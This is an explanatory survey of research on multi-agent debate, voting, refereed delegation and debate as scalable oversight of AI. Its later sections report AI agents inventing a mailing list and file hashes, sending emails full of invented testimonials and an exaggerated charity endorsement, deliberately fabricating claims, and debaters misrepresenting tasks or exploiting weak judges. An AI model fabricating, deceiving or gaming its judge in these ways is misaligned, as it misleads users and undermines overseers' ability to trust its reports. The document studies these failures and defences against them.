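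When the judges saw random verdicts, 89.5 per cent of their changes followed the majority. Shu takes this as evidence that labels influence judges even when they carry no information. But each random label had an 82 per cent chance of being "correct", so a set of six would have a majority for "correct" about 92 per cent of the time and for "incorrect" only about 1 per cent. Judges that tended to switch to "correct" whenever they reconsidered would produce a similar figure. A test in which the majority favoured each verdict equally often would distinguish between the two explanations.

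### Why one outside ballot changed nothing

Suppose a designer replaces one judge's vote with the result of an outside check. If the judges have voted 4–3 for "correct", replacing one of the four with a vote for "incorrect" reverses the result. If they have voted 5–2, the same replacement makes it 4–3, and "correct" still wins. However accurate the check is, it can matter only in a 4–3 split. Shu writes the expected change in accuracy as

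ΔA = P(4–3) × [P(fix | 4–3) − P(break | 4–3)]

where "fix" means reversing a wrong majority and "break" means reversing a right one.

Shu's outside check ran the code on a fixed fifth of the tests. Replacing each of the seven judges in turn with this check, on all 291 pieces of code, gave 2,037 trials per round. Before debate, the replacement changed the result in eight trials, always for the better. All eight came from two pieces of code with 4–3 votes, where replacing any one of the four majority judges reversed the result. After one round of debate, two 4–3 splits remained, but no replacement changed the result. After the second round, no 4–3 splits remained.

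The ballot's effect was therefore small even before debate, an average gain of 0.39 percentage points. Much of the difficulty comes from counting a test as one vote in seven. The full set of tests determined which code was correct, so any code that failed the outside check was certainly wrong. A rule that rejected such code regardless of the vote would work equally well before and after debate. A pass is weaker evidence because the bug may be in code the check did not run. When Shu let the check overrule the judges in both directions after debate, it corrected one wrong verdict and reversed two correct ones.

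Shu recommends running the check before the judges confer or even reconsider alone. This timing matters most when the check is too expensive to run on everything, because the judges' initial disagreements can help determine where to use it.

### The hard cases that dropped out

The sample shrank most in the first round, when Shu lost 277 of the 600 pieces to unreadable verdicts. Of the lost pieces, 31.1 per cent had begun as 4–3 splits, compared with 3.7 per cent of those that remained. The majority had been right about 70.8 per cent of the lost pieces and 92.0 per cent of the rest. The study therefore tested debate mostly on easy cases, and can't show whether the judges would also have converged on the hardest ones.

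One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without that judge, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round of debate, but only 298 pieces lasted to the end, so this check doesn't restore the missing half. The judges also had little room to argue, with excerpts of 400 characters and replies of at most 400 tokens. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8 to 97.2 per cent and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

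### Deciding before writing the reasons

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also compared debate with reconsidering alone, but over the same number of rounds. For each of three small open-weight models, three copies answered questions on knowledge, values and safety. Debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers, by about one percentage point for two of the models and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after solitary reconsideration, so reading other agents' answers did add shared errors in this experiment. By the formula for effective votes, three agents in a long debate were worth roughly one independent voter.

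The researchers also made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. Of the answers that Qwen3.5-9B changed during debate, 65.4 per cent were already settled at that point. When it reconsidered alone, the figure was 22.3 per cent. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, with 52.4 per cent in debate and 35.4 per cent alone.

An explanation written after such a change often justifies a choice the model has already made. The agent may still have responded to good reasons while reading. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning generally had more influence than its answer alone, though this varied by model. But when an agent gives a sensible reason for changing its mind, the transcript is poor evidence that the reason caused the change. Readers also gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its professional status,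 which is reasonable if the record is accurate.

### Two theorems about debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. Each time an agent reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

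Suppose three agents choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. Each then reads all three answers, including its own, which raises its total weight from 5 to 8.

| Right answers among the three | Chance of this happening | New weight on the right answer | New chance of answering correctly |
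|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 of 8 | 75.0% |

Averaged over the four outcomes, the new chance of answering correctly is exactly 60 per cent. The same holds for other starting points. If the weights total *A*, the right answer's share is *p* and the agent reads *n* answers, it expects *np* of them to be right, and its new expected share is

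(pA + np) / (A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A lucky first round makes the agents more accurate and an unlucky one makes them less accurate, but these effects cancel on average. The theorem requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among the agents it reads, which is the case when identical agents all read one another.

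A majority vote still helps, because at least two of the three first answers are right 64.8 per cent of the time. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the majority is right 64.2 per cent of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before on average, but they are more likely to be wrong together because they have all read the same answers.

Choi and colleagues also tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without debate averaged 76.9 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 per cent and a single agent 72.1 per cent. Voting scored 99 per cent on arithmetic and debate 76, but the two averaged about the same on the other six benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting led by about two points even when arithmetic was excluded. Both models are small and old by current standards.

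In the same year, Hu and others (not the team that wrote about driving agents) proved that debate can beat a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents the two theorems together. In Hu's model, the agents' replies depend on a hidden concept, such as the correct way to understand the question. For each possible concept, an agent multiplies the probabilities of the replies under that concept. If at least one first reply fits the true concept better than any other concept, reading it raises the expected accuracy of the next round. Under some further conditions, the debate's final answer is then more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers.

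The theorems differ over whether a right answer can carry more weight than a wrong one. Suppose one agent offers a proof that is ten times as likely to appear if the answer is X, and two others give vague replies that are each twice as likely if the answer is Y. In Choi's model, an agent counts the replies and moves towards Y. In Hu's, it weighs them by multiplying the odds, which gives 10 / (2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1 in favour of X. Debate should therefore help most when agents can recognise a good argument, and least when the replies look equally plausible.

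Hu's model also assumes that, given the concept, an agent's next reply doesn't depend on what others have written. Agents that copy each other break this assumption, so multiplying their replies overcounts the evidence, as it did when three agents had seen the same inspection.

Some evidence suggests that right answers do carry extra weight. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. On the mathematics questions, communication improved the groups' accuracy, and agents with the right answer influenced the others most. But a vote on the agents' first answers also improves accuracy, and takes less computation, so debate has to improve accuracy by more than a vote does to be the better method.

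Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth could improve debate by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. Five rounds of debate with Qwen then averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy, well above voting. A real system has no answer key, so they also tried stopping agents from abandoning the majority's answer. This improved debate, but it stayed slightly below a simple vote.

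Yoa and colleagues start a debate only when one might help. A lead agent answers alone and consults another agent only if the probabilities behind its answer suggest that it is unsure. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent and performed about as well as groups that used many more. However, if the lead agent is confident but wrong, no other agent checks its answer.

### Passing on the conflict instead of a winner

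Disagreement can also disappear before agents start talking, because many shared memories hold conflicting facts but return only the newest or most trusted one. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, compared this approach with showing three debating agents all the conflicting facts, along with who wrote each one and how much evidence supported it.

For 122 questions about past conversations, the researchers planted a false fact dated 30 days after the true one, so that a preference for recent facts would favour the lie. They scored answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. Showing the whole conflict raised F1 from 0.116 to 0.456 and reduced the number of questions on which the lie succeeded from 22 to 7.

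That gain came after the researchers raised the limit on each search from 40 facts to 200. Under the original limit, the planted contradiction appeared in the search results in only 12 of 51 cases, and the gain on questions with planted lies was 0.084. The researchers reported both results. The agents may also have had a clue that a careful attacker would hide, because every planted fact came from a writer outside the debate and the prompt named the writers.

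A filter meant to keep lies out of the memory lowered F1 by 0.075. It rejected only three planted facts but marked 123 existing facts, some of them true, as out of date. It treated facts as trustworthy if they were about people and things the memory already mentioned, and plausible lies always are.

### Marking support and contradiction

Even when a group can see all the answers, it may count repetition as support. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMA, a system that labels each pair of answers as supporting each other, contradicting each other or uncertain. It then looks for inconsistent triangles. If answer A supports B and B supports C, but A contradicts C, at least one label should be rechecked. With +1 for support and −1 for contradiction, a triangle is inconsistent if its three labels multiply to −1.

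SIGMA groups compatible answers and has a representative of one group challenge another's. A model then chooses the final answer from the evidence without being told how many agents were in each group. In one case, two of three agents gave the same wrong answer, and SIGMA chose the third agent's correct one.

Across six benchmarks, SIGMA averaged 89.4 per cent, 0.84 percentage points above the best competing method. Its cross-examination sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. Language models without outside tools assign the labels and make the final decision, so they may share the agents' misconceptions. When all the first answers agree, SIGMA returns that answer without checking it.

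### Sending some disagreements to a person

More discussion may not be the right way to settle a question that has no correct answer. In Zou's experiment, discussing political statements often moved the groups' opinions to the right. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports a similar problem with conventions. Agents met in random pairs and earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word their members tended to avoid when choosing alone. The group size at which the outcome became virtually certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Testing one agent or a small group may therefore reveal little about what a large group will choose.

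Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose using agents' reasons to decide how to handle a disagreement. They tested this on 600 social media posts. Five copies of a model, each told to emphasise a different concern such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, decided whether to keep or remove each post. A program measured how similar their reasons were. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much people had disagreed about the same posts.

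| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Proposed action | Posts | Disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Agree | Decide, and keep the different reasons | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Disagree | Gather more context or discuss again | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Disagree | Ask a person | 76 | 0.782 |

If agents describe a post in the same way but reach different verdicts, they may be giving different weight to the same values, and more facts won't settle that disagreement. If they describe it differently, one of them may have missed the context. These are default rules, and any case could go to a person, for example because the law requires it.

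People disagreed more about the posts that divided the agents. But the two kinds of disagreement had similar scores, 0.751 and 0.782, which gives little support for treating them differently. The table also shows that people were often divided about posts where the agents agreed for similar reasons, which casts doubt on deciding those cases automatically. Wawer and Chudziak call the check preliminary, and it didn't test whether their rules lead to better decisions.

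### When to overturn a majority

On factual questions, a system may be able to learn when a minority is worth following. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the agents were still split 2–1 on 39.1 per cent of them, so debate doesn't always remove disagreement as quickly as it did in Shu's study. Some of the difference might be because many of these questions had more than two possible answers, or because one agent had instructions to resist conformity.

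The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, or 25.5 per cent. Always following it would therefore greatly reduce accuracy, and a rule for overturning majorities improves accuracy only if more than half of its reversals are right. The researchers trained a small decision-tree classifier on 22 features of each debate, including how often agents changed position, whether the minority offered new arguments and how much each side endorsed the other's reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.71 percentage points.

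When GPT-4o read the same debates and decided for itself, it made more correct reversals than the classifier but also more wrong ones. Of its 164 reversals, 70 were correct and 94 were wrong, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. He et al. suggest that GPT-4o shared the debaters' blind spots. The classifier also made far fewer reversals, which may explain much of its advantage.

Training the classifier requires questions with known answers, and the researchers used those answers to choose a separate threshold for each benchmark. With a single threshold for all six, the gain fell to 1.08 points. The gain was largest on school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct, perhaps because it is easy to see in a debate about a calculation when someone has found a mistake. The classifier acts only on split votes, so it could not have corrected the 22 errors on which Shu's judges ended up unanimous.

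## Narrowing a dispute to one step that can be checked

A classifier that reads a debate can only estimate which side is right. A referee is a third party that decides between two opposed claims but can check only a small part of the work. When both sides got their answers by running the same program, a referee can do better than the classifier by looking for a step where the two runs diverge, then running that step itself.

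Suppose a company pays two servers to run a program of 1,048,576 steps. They start from the same data but report different results, and the company can't afford to run the whole program. It can settle the dispute as follows:

1. Each server sends a fingerprint of its final state, meaning everything in the program's memory. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the data. Finding different data with the same code is infeasible in practice, so a server can't substitute another state later.
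2. The referee asks both servers for the fingerprint of their state after step 524,288, which is halfway.
3. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the second half. If they differ, it searches the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains. Both servers agree on the state before this step, so the referee runs the step from there and rejects any server whose result doesn't match.

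If the runs first differ at step 700,001, the fingerprints match at the first check, after step 524,288, differ at the second, after step 786,432, and match at the third, after step 655,360. Each round halves the range, so the search takes 20 rounds for a program of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps and 21 for one twice as long.

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method in 2011 for buying computation from servers the buyer doesn't trust. They called it refereed delegation, and several blockchain systems later adopted it.

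### What the guarantee needs

As long as at least one server is honest, the referee accepts the honest result, however many other servers lie. The referee checks the disputed step instead of counting votes, so six colluding servers cannot outvote one honest server.

Both agents must also run the same fixed program, with the same data and random choices. If each agent plans its own work, they have no common sequence of steps to search.

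Finally, honest servers must get exactly the same numbers, but computers often don't. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums in different ways, so two honest servers can get different results, and one of them would look like it had cheated.

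### Adapting the method to machine learning

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks, whose states can take up many gigabytes. Fingerprinting the full training state of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after every training step would add a lot of time. The servers instead record their state at intervals. Each server sends all its fingerprints, fewer than 100, at once, which is quicker than searching by halves. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the servers rerun the stretch leading up to it, recording their state more often. They repeat this until only one training step remains. With 20 records at each level, the rerunning adds 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the original work, which is less than 6 per cent.

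Even one training step may be too much for the referee to recompute, so Verde narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's specification. If they disagree about its inputs, they must prove where the inputs came from. The referee recomputes the operation only if they disagree about its output. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

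To make the arithmetic reproducible, Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of the sums. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, it added 67 per cent to the training time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so two servers together did about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run. On an older T4 GPU, it added 374 per cent, which brought the total to about 9.5 times. Cryptographic proofs need only one server and no honest rival, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original task. The library worked only for programs that run on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs.

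Verde settles only whether a server ran the program correctly. If two honest servers query the same incomplete sales database, they will report the same wrong total, and the referee will have no dispute to examine.

### Rerunning part of an agent's answer

A receiver can use the same principle without a second server. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a way to check whether an agent used the model and prompt it claims. The agent might have used a cheaper model or inserted a false sentence into a genuine answer.

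A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. With the same model, settings, random seed, software and hardware, it always writes the same text. A validator can therefore check part of an answer by giving the model the prompt and the text before that part, having it write the part again, and comparing the result with the original. In one test, generating a 792-token answer took 32.1 seconds, checking its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds, and checking 400 tokens took 19.9 seconds.

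Suppose the answer has *k* segments, *f* of which the agent has altered, and *q* validators each check *r* segments at random. The chance that at least one validator finds an altered segment is

1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two altered segments out of 20, five validators checking one segment each catch the agent 41 per cent of the time and ten catch it 65 per cent of the time. If the ten check two segments each, the figure rises to 89 per cent. By then, however, they have checked 20 segments between them, and a single validator could have regenerated all 20 for the same work and been certain to find the change. Sampling saves work overall when the agent has replaced most of the answer, because almost any segment will then reveal it.

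When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of GPU and checked it on another, the check failed even though nobody had altered anything. The validator also needs its own copy of the model, so outsiders cannot check proprietary models.

A match shows that the stated model produces this text from the stated prompt, but not that the text is true. Chong and colleagues note that their method doesn't prevent hallucination. If the data agent's model outputs a made-up revenue figure after a query times out, it will output the same figure when the validator runs it again. A match also doesn't show that the tool results in the prompt were genuine. Showing that requires a signed record from the tool itself.

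### Two opposed sides before a judge

Most disputes between language-model agents are about arguments in words, which can't be checked by rerunning a program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to narrow these disputes too. Two agents give answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks a winner. Each debater gains only if the other loses, unlike peers who confer and then vote. The method was meant for training, on the reasoning that a model should learn to tell the truth if it can win only by doing so.

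A debate about counting shows how a weak judge might decide a hard question. There are 172 prime numbers below 1,024, but Alice claims there are 173. The judge asks her to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She answers 97 and 76. These add up to 173, so at least one must be wrong. Bob points to the upper half, which really has 75, and Alice has to divide her 76 the same way. After ten rounds, a single number remains, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's totals add up and that 1,001 is 7 × 143, and therefore not prime.

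Irving and colleagues expressed the power of debate in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that can do only a modest amount of computing, meaning an amount that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question *q*. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob one reply *y*, she can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement such that, for every reply, the judge sides with her. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can also grow as a polynomial, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge alone could settle only problems solvable in polynomial time.

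The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge that never misapplies its own test. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and left open, as an empirical question, whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Human judges are less reliable than the theorem's judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who carry out a check incorrectly, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how judges interpret it.

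### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count them himself and see which half was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

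Suppose N is the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more, and they repeat this until a single number is left for the judge to check. That number almost certainly won't be a factor.

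In refereed delegation, the honest server has its own value for every intermediate state, so comparing values always locates the error. But Bob's reason for believing that N isn't prime is unrelated to Alice's ranges, so he has no values of his own to compare with hers.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 will miss it 98 per cent of the time. The judge can't distrust all long arguments either, because an honest argument may also need hundreds of steps to be right, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, a few sound steps and two debaters who disagree about the chance of a hidden flaw, and Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem.

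One solution is to make the debaters write down the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) uses this approach to design debates that an honest debater can win with realistic computing power. For a large program, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would take much of the effort that debate was supposed to save.

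### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and either accepts Bob's probability or bets that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges the claim that remains. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right. She also receives a small reward at the start, which depends on whether Bob's first estimate supports her claim.

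In the factoring example, Bob can rate N's chance of being prime at zero and give each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. This is consistent if he expects exactly one of the ten ranges to contain a factor. Alice can't profit from the flaw in her argument because she doesn't know which range that is either. She will probably pick a range with no factor, on which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he will be off by about one point.

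Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. The work he needs is a multiple of hers that includes a factor of 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice must split her claims into only a few parts. The proof also assumes that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. Irving has acknowledged that it wouldn't hold if she were a much stronger model, which is common when one agent reviews another's work.

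An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because if each step fails 1 per cent of the time and no two ever fail together, the proof is always wrong.

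With *d* rounds after the opening claim, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

on a scale where one round can pay up to 1. For three rounds, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one hundred-millionth when ρ is 100. Training a model on a reward that small would be very hard. An unstable argument gives Alice no such guarantee even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The researchers prefer this error to accepting a false claim. They also corrected a mistake in their main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.

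In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of their work, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscation. The protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given, and its definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that nobody yet knows whether most true claims have stable arguments.

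### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help judges answer reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better in some later experiments, partly because of their design. The judge couldn't see the text but the debaters could quote it, so a good debate supplied missing evidence. Debate was also usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. More recent studies show the judge everything, or compare its answers before and after the debate.

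Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one of them true, in three turns of up to 100 words. All 507 people across the study's conditions were non-experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

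| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy barely changed people's accuracy, which was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. But the people who watched debates started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and ended less than eight points above it. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate first did not raise accuracy further. The AI judges knew more at the start, so they had less to gain, and most are well behind current models.

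Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, chose whether to agree instead of being assigned a side. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and both arguments. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well they recognise right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

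Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two of five pairs where debate didn't help, the critic had no real advantage and the judges checked less after hearing from it. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, 67 to 82 per cent of correct verdicts involved some checking without a critic, compared with 16 to 31 per cent with one. Further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing, so a single independent critique gave about the same benefit for less money. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a designer can measure whether it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks what it says.

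Competition can also make a judge worse. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models debate whether an AI-written response contained a mistake. On a score that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms, competitive debate fell 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone for four of the six pairs. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. The researchers also proved that competition alone does not guarantee improvement. Each side's only goal is to win, so both may send messages unrelated to the truth, from which even a perfect judge would learn nothing. Asking the models to concede good points, and checking their quotations against the source, produced the only format that beat the better single model on average.

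Training may change how debaters behave. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their scoring less than models trained in the standard way, on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite a study in which rewards from a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

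### When both sides are wrong

Refereed delegation exposes a wrong step in one side's work without showing that the other side's work is correct. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if two dishonest servers report different wrong results, the referee will catch one and accept the other's result. If both report the same wrong result, the referee never gets involved.

Many debate experiments exclude this problem by making sure one side is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave two strong models expert-level questions and studied cases where they disagreed and one had the right answer. In a standard debate, both models had to defend their first answers, and a weaker judge was right 49.2 per cent of the time. When the models could instead look for the crux of their disagreement and change sides, the judge's accuracy was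 62.1 per cent.

Changing sides creates a new risk, which Jiang and colleagues call the agreement trap: the model with the right answer gives it up, and both end up wrong. Suppose the judge accepts whatever the models agree on and otherwise picks the right side with probability *s*. Its accuracy is then

P(both right) + s × P(still divided)

If the models end up both right in 50 per cent of cases, both wrong in 15 per cent and divided in 35 per cent, a judge with an *s* of 60 per cent is right 71 per cent of the time. If the models had never changed sides, the judge would have been right 60 per cent of the time. Letting the models agree helps only if their agreements are right more often than the judge would be when choosing between them. A weak judge gains the most from this arrangement but is also the least able to notice when the models have agreed on something false.

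The critics in Elasky's study could agree with a wrong solution, and most of their errors came from doing so. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores came within three points of the critics', so the judges probably adopted many of the critics' mistakes along with their insights. A judge can reject both sides only if the rules allow that verdict and the judge has some evidence from outside the debate. In the sales report, a judge might find that the analyst's $4.6 million wrongly includes refunds and rule for the data agent's $4.2 million, even though that figure leaves out the northern region.

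## False reports passed down a chain, and messages that carry their evidence

A judge or referee gets involved only when agents disagree, and sometimes no agent disputes a false report. This happened in 2025 in the AI Village, the project whose agents later hunted for saboteurs. Four agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' account, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

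All four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox but ended up with only the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarised and that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported hashes for the missing files. A hash can confirm a file's contents only if somebody recomputes it from the file. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time.

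### How an invention became a memory

Each Village agent keeps a memory file, which becomes part of its prompt, and summarises the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich, an outside observer, points out in the essay *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that these summaries keep conclusions but can lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. o3 also had a habit of inventing placeholder data when it couldn't find the real data, and later treating the placeholder as genuine.

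Once the others had copied the list into their memories, each agent had its own note, which seemed to confirm what the other agents reported. All four notes came from one invention, although they looked like four pieces of evidence. Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiment with a lying witness, where honest agents could keep repeating the false account after the liar had left. They recommend that systems separate first-hand evidence from repetition and check where each claim came from.

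Corrections from people didn't always help. In one incident Kozobarich describes, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they thought they were being gaslit. The agents had logs of their search, but these were no evidence that the document existed.

### Three hundred emails

Later in 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

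Some of the emails promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, giving them "social proof". In later emails, Sonnet claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted it, and Opus 4.1 claimed that Heifer was "deploying globally". Opus had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, so it had the evidence to avoid the mistake.

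Most of the same agents also made false claims when nobody had misled them at the start. While promoting a puzzle game, they began to invent users and testimonials after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails across the two campaigns, all of them truthful.

The organisers also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Most of the false statements came with no expressed intention to deceive, so a monitor looking only for such intentions would have missed them. Tekofsky describes the Village as a source of existence proofs rather than measurements, because it runs one copy of each model with one accumulated memory. Later models did better, and GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

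### How a false claim spreads without a liar

We can't tell from the Village how much of the harm came from agents talking to each other, because some of them might have made the same mistakes alone. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) separated the mistakes agents make alone from those caused by communication. Groups of three agents answered questions about common sense, facts and morals. Some of the agents also received a passage that supported a wrong answer, with no hint that it might be false. No agent was told to deceive. Each group ran on one of three open-weight models.

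An agent working alone lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy when it read a false passage relevant to the question. Irrelevant passages and filler text usually lowered its accuracy by no more than six points. Rewriting the false claim as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

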